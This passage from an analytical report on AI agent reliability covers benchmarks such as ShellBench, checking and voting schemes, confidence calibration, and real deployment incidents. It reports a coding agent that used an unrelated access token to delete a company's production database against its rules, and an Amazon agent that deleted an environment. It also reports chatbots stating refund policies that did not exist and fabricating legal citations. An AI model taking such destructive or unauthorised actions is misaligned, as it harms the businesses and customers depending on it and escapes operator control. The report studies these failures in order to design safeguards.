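Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the overall scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 gives a constant rate, and a k below 1 gives a falling rate. For AI agents, k was about 0.6. This makes a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives less than 40 seconds. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right, but an accounts department would care about that level of reliability.

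Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same falling failure rate overall, because the hard tasks fail early and leave the easy ones. The falling rate therefore doesn't show that an agent gets safer as it goes along. METR has evidence of such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest.

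The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. An invoice might take a clerk ten minutes, but the finance team can't work out an agent's error rate on invoices from that figure or from a 12-hour horizon on software tasks.

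### One wrong supplier number

These curves don't show what happens to an error within a task. Suppose the forty chairs come from Harlow Seating, supplier 4471. The vendor search returns the right number, but the agent writes 4417, which belongs to a sister company, Harlow Storage. The buyer already paid this invoice last week.

| Step | What the agent does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Looks up the supplier and writes down 4417 | A valid supplier number |
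| 4 | Compares the bank account with the one on file for 4417 | A match, because the sister companies share an account |
| 5–7 | Fetches the order and the receipt under order number 7731 | Quantities, prices and delivery all agree |
| 8 | Searches past invoices from 4417 | No duplicate, because the paid invoice is under 4471 |
| 9 | Reads the payment terms for 4417 | 14 days, where Harlow Seating allows 30 |
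| 10–11 | Enters the invoice and schedules $4,800 | The software accepts both |
| 12 | Writes to the finance team | "Supplier 4417: bank account matched, no duplicate found, payment scheduled." |

Only step 3 went wrong. At every later step, the agent read its records correctly and drew a reasonable conclusion from them, so this isn't self-conditioning, and a reasoning model could carry the wrong number forward just as easily. By step 12, a matching bank account and a search that found no duplicates seemed to support the number, but the match was a coincidence and the agent had searched in the wrong place.

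Next month, an agent in a new session needs Harlow Seating's supplier number, looks up its last invoice in the accounts, and finds 4417. The mistake from an agent's notes is now in the company's books, so a reviewer who compares the new invoice with the previous one will find that the numbers match.

The purchase order lists supplier 4471, so comparing the supplier numbers at step 5 would have exposed the error when fixing it took only another lookup. After step 11, the company has to ask for its money back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which failures also tended to start early and show symptoms late.

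### What checking changes

Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps, and a check after each step catches 90% of the errors and makes the agent redo the step correctly. The check lowers the error rate to 0.1% per step, which raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to about 90%. A check that caught only half of the errors would raise it to 61%.

If the redo fails 1% of the time, like any other step, the overall chance of success is almost as high as with a perfect redo. But if the agent misread a smudged invoice and reads it the same way again, the redo doesn't fix the error. If half of the redos repeat the mistake and there is no further check, the chance of success over 100 steps is only 58%.

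Frequent checks reduce the work an agent has to repeat after an error. If each step has a 1% chance of error, and a perfect check comes only after step 100 and sends the agent back to the beginning whenever it finds an error, the agent would need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 270 steps. With a perfect check after every step, it would repeat only the failed steps and need about 101 in total.

The check also has to use information that doesn't depend on the error. In the Harlow example, the agent tested the supplier number against the bank account filed under that same number, so the test passed. Checks that miss the same errors as the agent are a wider problem for automatic safeguards. The agent must also still be able to correct the error when the check finds it. It can correct a draft invoice as often as necessary, but a check that runs after the bank has sent the money can only detect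 the loss.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) checked every step of a very long task, the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. Shojaee and colleagues had seen reasoning models' accuracy collapse on this disk-moving puzzle. The twenty-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand errors.

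Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to a model for each move. The model was given the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often meant that the model had become confused. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning, the system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

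If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins by getting k votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.999, requiring a lead of three votes results in about one wrong decision in a billion, so the full puzzle has a 99.9% chance of being solved. With a lead of two, the chance would be only 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

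The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and some weren't. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of sampling. When Meyerson and colleagues kept the long and malformed answers in the count, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding those answers reduced the problem.

Voting doesn't always help much on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues gained very little from majority votes on their running-total task. One possible reason is that their model's context still contained its earlier mistakes, while MAKER started each call with a clean prompt.

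The puzzle is also much easier to check than office work. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each position then has exactly one right move, and a program can tell whether two answers agree by comparing them character by character. A short line of text describes the entire situation, and nothing changes between moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution and not insight, and they leave open which real tasks can be broken into such small pieces.

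Parts of the invoice task come close. Comparing two bank accounts or forty line items has one right answer, though an ordinary program would do it better than a vote. Voting is less suited to deciding whether invoice 2291-B repeats 2291-A, because every voter reads the same misleading records. Voting helps only when the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model recognises the duplicate 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three will pick the right answer only 23% of the time, so the company would pay for extra calls and get a less accurate decision than a single call would give.

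## How reliable agents are on office work

An agent that recognises 40% of duplicate invoices might catch the same ones on every run, perhaps those where both invoices carry the same number, and always miss the rest. Another agent with the same average might catch any given duplicate on about two runs in five. The first agent is far easier to work with, because the accounts department can find out which duplicates it misses and have a clerk look for those.

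Most tests report only the average. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, notes that existing benchmarks mainly describe whether an agent gets the work done and how well. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow a broader idea of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide it into four parts:

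- **Consistency** is how far an agent gets the same outcome when it repeats the same task.
- **Robustness** is how well it copes with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a tool that times out or a customer who words a request differently.
- **Predictability** is how well its stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded.
- **Safety**, in a narrow sense, is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

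The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent can get a perfect consistency score without ever completing the task.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 10% of its tasks therefore scores 0.975, the same as an agent with severe violations in 2.5%, though a finance team would prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average over tasks and has the same problem.

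### Success in any run or in every run

Two measures describe how an agent does over several attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With an 80% chance of success per attempt, pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 51.2%.

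Pass@k suits work where somebody can easily recognise a right answer. A programmer, for example, can ask for three versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests. Pass@k doesn't suit payments, because a wrong first attempt may already have sent the money. If the same supplier bills the company every month, the finance team wants to know whether the agent will get the whole year right, and pass^12 is closer to measuring that. The expected number of wrong payments still depends on pass@1, the success rate for a single attempt.

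Because a benchmark averages these figures over many tasks, the gap between pass^3 and the cube of pass@1 shows how far failures cluster on particular tasks. The two would be equal if every task were equally hard. If some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, pass^3 is higher, because the agent almost always succeeds on the easy tasks in all three attempts.

### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark was GAIA, whose questions require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. They used 165 of its 466 questions. The second was τ-bench, in which the agent works in customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database, and issues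 refunds or cancels flights according to the airline's policy.

Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. This raised every agent's accuracy. It also made the agents look better at judging their own work, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

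Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times. Where the model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs they renamed data fields, changed date formats or made tool calls fail. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to check the records of the runs for broken rules.

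Over these 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, whose open-ended tasks leave more ways to fail. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on only some attempts. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes an audit harder. The computing resources they used on identical GAIA tasks also varied a lot.

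Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. A simpler explanation may be that small models fail the hardest tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistency.

Rewording the task caused more trouble than making the tools fail. That is worrying for an invoice agent, since one manager might write "hold anything with new bank details" and another "check with me if a supplier's account has changed". But the fault test was mild. According to the published pseudocode, the test software made 20% of tool calls fail and retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would have ended in a lasting fault. An accounting system that goes down for an hour would be a harder test.

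Rule-breaking was less common in the newest models, and severe violations were rare. Across all the models, the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that they used only one harness for each, and that a model graded safety. The τ-bench results also rest on only 26 tasks, so a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points.

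### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test from November 2026, includes current models and five harnesses. The OpenClaw Foundation led the work, and its own harness was one of the five. The test has 100 tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. Most of the tasks come with a short request and a workspace of emails, receipts, spreadsheets and other files, with a median of 188 files per task. Some of the files are out of date or contradict each other. The requests come from people's personal lives, such as choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic, but some tasks, such as reconciling freight charges, are work that an accounts department might do.

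Each of twelve models attempted every task three times in each harness at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model did not run in one harness, so there were 53,100 runs in total. Ninety of the tasks have a list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The other ten have their own automatic tests.

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%, and the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, 18.8%. Raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest added only 3 to 4 points to the three leaders' scores. The harness made little difference on average, although Sol scored 53% in Claude Code and 63–65% in the other four harnesses. An attempt cost an estimated 19 cents in tokens with Sol and $1.10 with Astra, so a company that chose Sol could spend the savings of about 91 cents an attempt on checking.

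### What the 75% figure measures

In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reports that Astra completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 48.8% all three times (pass^3). Its accuracy on a single attempt was 62.5%. In *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, an article for the newsletter The Deep View, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that Astra was 75% accurate in one test and that the number fell to 49% when the test was repeated twice. This reads as though the model got worse, but both figures describe the same sets of three attempts.

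If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, an agent with that accuracy would succeed on all three attempts at only 24% of the tasks (0.625³ ≈ 0.244) and at least once on 95%. Astra's actual figures are much closer together, and a simple mixture of easy, hopeless and uncertain tasks comes close to reproducing them.

| | Single attempt | At least once in three | All three times |
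|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's results | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |
| Equally hard tasks, independent attempts | 62.5% | 94.7% | 24.4% |
| 44 tasks always right, 20 always wrong, 36 with an even chance | 62.0% | 75.5% | 48.5% |

The real tasks surely vary more smoothly than those in the last row, but the general pattern is clear and resembles METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded at some long tasks and always failed at others.

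Astra completed under half the tasks on all three attempts, but for a given average success rate, it is better for failures to be concentrated in the same tasks. If Astra reliably fails on invoices that bundle several orders, the company can give those to a clerk. Astra failed all three attempts on about 25% of tasks, and retrying those won't help. Results were mixed on another 26%, where one successful trial run is a poor guide to the next.

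Inconsistent grading may explain some of the mixed results. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the twelve models tested, graded the 90 tasks that had criteria, judging each attempt once. When Koc and colleagues had 40 unchanged submissions judged repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. The scores therefore probably understate the agents' consistency somewhat.

### Would a better model solve the problem?

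One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that a capable enough model will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it would be right to report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can also fail in different ways. One may fail on the same tasks every time, which lets its developers identify and fix them, while the other fails on different ones each time.

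On ShellBench, Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 passed nearly the same share of attempts (47.4% and 47.0%), but Opus succeeded three times running in 29.4% of cases and Muse in 26.0%. The difference is modest, and with only 100 tasks it could be partly luck.

The stronger evidence in ShellBench instead suggests that better agents are also more consistent. Of Astra's successful attempts, 78% belonged to a set of three successes, compared with 45% for GPT-6 Luna. Part of this difference is automatic, because an agent that fails less often has fewer chances to break a run of successes. Still, a company that moved from Luna to Astra would get a better and more consistent agent. The objection seems right about the direction, but a model that fails more than a third of its attempts is far from the point where reliability needs no separate attention.

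Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They write that inconsistency is merely annoying when a person reviews every suggestion, but this assumes that the reviewer notices the bad ones.

### Wrong payments and missing information

The most striking result for an accounts department comes from a single task, reconciling freight charges. In 214 of 531 submissions (40.3%), agents recommended paying something twice, paying a wrong total, or including June's charges in the payment for May. The submissions came from all twelve models, from Astra down to Luna. The result shows that agents readily make this kind of mistake when the records make it easy, but 40.3% is not an error rate for invoices in general.

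Across the benchmark, 15.7% of runs failed at least one safety criterion. The rate was lower for the leading models, at 9.4% for Astra and 9.7% for Sol. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed a safety criterion. In the clinic task, for instance, an agent could use a private calendar entry to pick a suitable appointment but was not allowed to reveal the entry in its reply.

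The safety criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. In one task, 79.5% of submissions failed because they did not ensure that someone would collect a child from school, and an answer that never mentioned the child counted as a failure. Koc and colleagues classify six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in the tasks for public release the same way.

The judge also made mistakes in both directions. Human annotators agreed with its verdict on 81 of 84 safety criteria that it had passed, but on only 10 of 17 that it had failed. Because about 94% of safety criteria passed, the small share passed wrongly amounts to roughly as many errors as the larger share failed wrongly. The true pass rate may well be close to the reported one, though a sample of 17 failed criteria is too small to be sure.

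Rubio-Licht reports that 51% of failures to complete a task involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same 51%. If these figures are right, better search would fix only a small share of these failures, because the agent usually had the information but left it out of its answer.

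The dinner task is an extreme example. The agent had to choose a restaurant that four people could reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that settled the budget and the timing. It chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only because the agent didn't name the files.

Koc and colleagues rescored the same submissions to find out how much of Astra's 37.5% failure rate depended on criteria that might not matter to users. Without the criteria about naming sources, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When they also dropped the criteria about stale information, it reached 74.7%. Dropping the criteria about stale information is too generous for office work, since paying from last year's price list is a real mistake. Naming sources also has some value there, because a reviewer checking "due in 14 days" doesn't have to look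 for the contract if the agent adds "terms taken from the March contract".

### Professional tasks

In June 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks in 55 fields. They developed the tasks with over 250 industry experts. On the hardest tier, agents fully completed an average of fewer than 1% of tasks across the common combinations of model and harness.

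Overall results were higher, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passing 24% of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passing 22%, and Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok all below 16%, according to the student newspaper the Daily Californian (quoted in UCLA Faculty Association, *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI*, 2026). These results led to headlines such as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's main authors, said the team wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027.

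The exam is a poor guide to what an accounts department should expect from agents today. The researchers ran it before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 existed, and its tasks include audio processing and theoretical physics. In late 2026 Astra solved nearly all of a set of well-defined research problems in physics, so scores on some of the exam's tasks may have changed a great deal.

Benchmarks can also make agents look better than they would be in a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three other tests of professional work for the research group Epoch AI. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job. An employee also has to work out what needs doing and remember earlier conversations,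 such as one with the finance manager last month.

### How much error is left

The first premise of the case for human review was that agents make mistakes often enough to matter. This holds for the best models of November 2026 on varied work in messy files. Astra failed one attempt in four even under the lenient rescoring, and it failed a safety criterion in about one run in eleven. No plausible grading mistake would lower these rates enough for a company to ignore them.

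The premise is less certain for a narrow, repetitive job. Most of the chair company's invoices may be simple, and an agent could handle those far better than it handles ShellBench tasks. No general benchmark can settle this, so the company has to test the agent on its own past invoices. If the agent processes 300 randomly chosen invoices without a mistake, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below 1%. Running 100 invoices three times each would provide weaker evidence, because failures cluster on particular invoices. The second and third runs would mostly repeat the first run's results, and the test would cover fewer of the unusual invoices that cause errors.

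Even at 1%, some wrong payments remain, and it would be convenient if the agent could point them out.

### Does the agent know which ones it got wrong?

Many people would like to review an agent's work only when its confidence score is low. Whether this can work depends on two easily confused properties of those scores.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual rate of success. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores separate successes from failures, measured by how often a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An agent with perfect discrimination scores the success higher every time, while one that assigns scores at random does so half the time.

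An agent's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without showing which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent gets 95% of invoices right and reports 95% confidence on every one. A manager could use that figure to estimate the month's losses, but because every invoice has the same score, the scores don't help anyone decide which ones to check.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The GAIA result deserves more weight because an agent that gets 90% of τ-bench's 26 tasks right fails on only two or three, which gives little evidence about discrimination. Both properties were modestly worse on GAIA's harder questions, where a warning would be most useful.

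Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and gets 50 wrong, and an accountant checks the 200 with the lowest confidence scores. Those 200 would include all 50 errors if the scores separated correct invoices from errors perfectly, compared with about 10 if the scores were no better than random selection. If a correctly processed invoice scored higher than an incorrectly processed one 75% of the time, the 200 would include roughly 26 errors (assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width). The other 24 wrong payments, which have higher confidence scores, would go out even if the accountant caught every error in the 200.

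A company would also have to ask for the score earlier than Rabanser and colleagues did. They asked after the agent had finished the task, when it could look back over everything it had done. For the invoice agent, that is after step 11, when it has already scheduled the payment. Rabanser and colleagues did not test how good the scores are when the agent is asked before it finishes.

An agent is also unlikely to report low confidence when nothing in the record looks wrong. After the agent wrote down 4417 as Harlow Seating's supplier number, it found a matching bank account, a matching order and no duplicate. From those results, an honest agent would report high confidence, and the $4,800 would be paid a second time.

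## What has gone wrong in real deployments

The second payment to Harlow Seating is a hypothetical example, but agents have done comparable damage at real companies. Four questions help explain each case: which failure began it, what let it through, what damage it did, and which check would have stopped it. The answers are usually incomplete, because companies rarely publish an agent's trajectory. Most of the public record comes from the people who suffered the damage, the companies whose tools they were using, and journalists who spoke to one side or both.

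### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) relays the account of the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent hit a credential mismatch (its login details didn't work) and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers used, and deleting it took about nine seconds.

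The agent needed an access token, a long password for software, to give Railway the order. It found one in a file unrelated to its task, according to a news report collected in the AI Incident Database as *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The news report says that all Railway tokens of this type carry blanket permissions. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

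The agent also happened to delete the volume through Railway's programming interface, which erased it at once, with no confirmation step and no undo. A volume deleted from the dashboard would have stayed recoverable for 48 hours. The same call made the backups look unavailable. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old, and that Crane spent hours with customers rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered everything from disaster backups that it keeps offsite, so the lasting harm was about 30 hours of disruption and a lot of manual work.

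Crane had meanwhile asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't verified this, and had broken its own rules. This reply, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation from the record in front of it, and an angry question makes an apology a likely reply. Some of what the agent wrote can be checked against the trajectory, such as whether it ever opened Railway's documentation, but what it "believed" about the volume can't. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with caution, since some came from the chatbot.

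The failure most likely began with a reasoning gap. The agent's instructions reportedly prohibited destructive commands without the user's approval, and if that rule was in its context, it should have stopped and asked. The assumption that the volume belonged only to staging looks more like a hallucination, because nothing in the known record supported it. However, the confession is the only evidence that the agent made that assumption.

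Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Requiring the word DELETE to be typed would not have been enough, because the agent could have typed it. A message to a person would probably have worked, though a tired engineer who also thought the volume was only for staging might have approved the deletion. A token that covered only web domains would have blocked the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo, even if nobody had noticed the mistake in advance. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions made through its API.

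### Amazon's outages

Amazon's case is harder to settle, because the company disputes much of what newspapers reported.

In December 2025, a system that customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that such changes normally need a second person's approval, but that the engineers hadn't required it this time.

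Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

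These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon disputes the blame but doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The company argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but they explain why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper's sources describe what started it. In the PocketOS case too, an agent chose deletion as a repair and its access rights allowed it. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect its AI products. Quinn advises companies on their Amazon bills and writes as a critic, and the accusation is an opinion about motives that adds no new facts about the outage.

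In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the Financial Times' reporting that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that, as a remedy, senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

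Amazon responded on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It also called the reports of new approval requirements false. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

Nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the sign-off rule exists. The journalists may have seen a plan that Amazon later dropped or softened. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the extra senior reviews as fact and as a lesson for other companies. A better example of Amazon adding a human check is the peer review it now requires for access to production systems, according to its February statement.

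The denial also covers only AI-written code, and bad advice can bring down a website too. Whether that advice was a hallucination depends on what "inferred" means. If the wiki page recommended the step, the tool correctly reported an out-of-date record, much like the invoice agent that reads old payment terms from the vendor list. If the tool added something that the page didn't contain, it hallucinated.

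A person was already in the loop, since the engineer read the AI's advice before acting on it. A second engineer might have known that the wiki page was old, but a date on the page would have made that clear to anyone who saw it. Releasing the change to a small part of the site first would have limited the damage even if everybody had missed the error. The extent of the damage is unknown. More than 22,000 users reported problems to an outage tracker during one of the March failures, but Amazon hasn't said whether that was the wiki incident, so nobody can fairly blame AI for that outage.

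### Refund rules that didn't exist

A company may have to compensate a customer when its chatbot describes a policy that doesn't exist. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket now and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

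The Air Canada case is better evidence about who pays for a chatbot's mistakes than about language models. The conversation took place in November 2022, before most companies used such models for customer service, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked.

An incident at Cursor in April 2025 more clearly involved a language model. Some customers were logged out whenever they switched computers, and a support bot that signed its emails "Sam" told one of them that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule. Customers cancelled their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised publicly, and the company began labelling replies written by AI.

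In both cases a false statement about policy reached the customer without review, and comparing it with the company's written policy would have exposed it. Having an employee approve every reply is harder to justify. If a review costs C$5 and each mistake costs C$812, reviewing every reply saves money only if more than about one in 160 contains such a mistake. Most customers who get a wrong answer never go to a tribunal.

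### Court filings with invented cases

Lawyers are supposed to check what they file with a court, so invented references in court filings show what can get past a responsible professional. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions on the subject, lists ten pieces of case law fabricated by ChatGPT in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case of June 2023. One lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. A colleague signed the filing without checking it. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

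The incident began with a plain hallucination. Two lawyers failed to catch it, though they could have caught it in a few minutes by looking up each case in a legal database.

The practice continued despite the publicity. By late December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the count had tripled to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026).

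That growth doesn't measure how often AI invents references, because more people now use AI to draft filings, judges look harder for fakes, and readers send new examples to the database. Nobody knows how many filings used AI and were accurate. The total also includes filings by people who represented themselves, without a lawyer to check their work, so it isn't a count of failed professional reviews. But the database leaves out any invented references that nobody caught.

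Better research tools only partly help. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found that AI legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they search real documents before answering. The library also mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". A program can check whether the authorities exist, and Charlotin has built one that checks references. Checking that they are accurately cited takes more work, because somebody has to read the judgment to see whether it supports the argument.

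### What can be undone

PocketOS got its data back and Moffatt got his money, but the rental companies still lost 30 hours. An action is reversible to the extent that a company can restore the earlier state once it learns of the mistake. Even if the company restores the data, losses from the time in between may remain.

Whether a deletion is reversible depends on the system that carries it out as much as on the request. At Railway it depended on the route the request took, and nothing in the agent's request showed that this route had no undo. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, since Claude judged this from the calls. People can also mistake a reversible deletion for a permanent one. For about a day, everyone at PocketOS thought their recent data was gone for good because they didn't know about the offsite backups.

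An undo window also helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the window closes. At PocketOS, someone noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. But a wrong payment can go unnoticed in the accounts for weeks. If the chance of someone noticing it were 5% each day, a two-day window would allow about 10% of wrong payments to be reversed, and a thirty-day window about 79%.

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, such as sending private data to the wrong person. A company can correct a false statement to a customer, but it may still have to honour what it said, as Air Canada found. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* summarises a survey by the communications company Sinch, in which exposure of customer data was the leading reason that companies withdrew customer-service agents, ahead of hallucination and risk to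 the brand.

### Why the totals are hard to read

Several surveys from 2026 put the share of companies with AI trouble at around three in four, but they counted different things, so the similar figures don't show agreement. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) quotes a figure from the standards company's own study of AI failures, which *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) dates to October. The other surveys come from Sinch (2026), the risk consultancy Kroll (2026) and IBM, whose results appear in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026).

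| Survey | What it counts | Among whom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | An "AI failure" in the past year | Organisations | 75% |
| Sinch | Withdrawing a live customer-communications agent after a governance failure | Companies that had deployed one | 74% |
| Kroll | A security incident involving AI, in the past two years | Organisations | 76% |
| IBM, via Nordqvist | An AI incident that reached the board or senior leadership in the past year | Executives at large employers in Europe and the Gulf | About 80% |

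BSI might count a chatbot that misstates a refund rule as a failure, but the error isn't a security incident and might never reach a board. The figures also have different denominators. Sinch's press release describes its figure as a share of "enterprises", but Sinch (2026) explains elsewhere that it covers only organisations that had reached production. If six in ten companies had reached production, 74% of them would be 44% of all companies.

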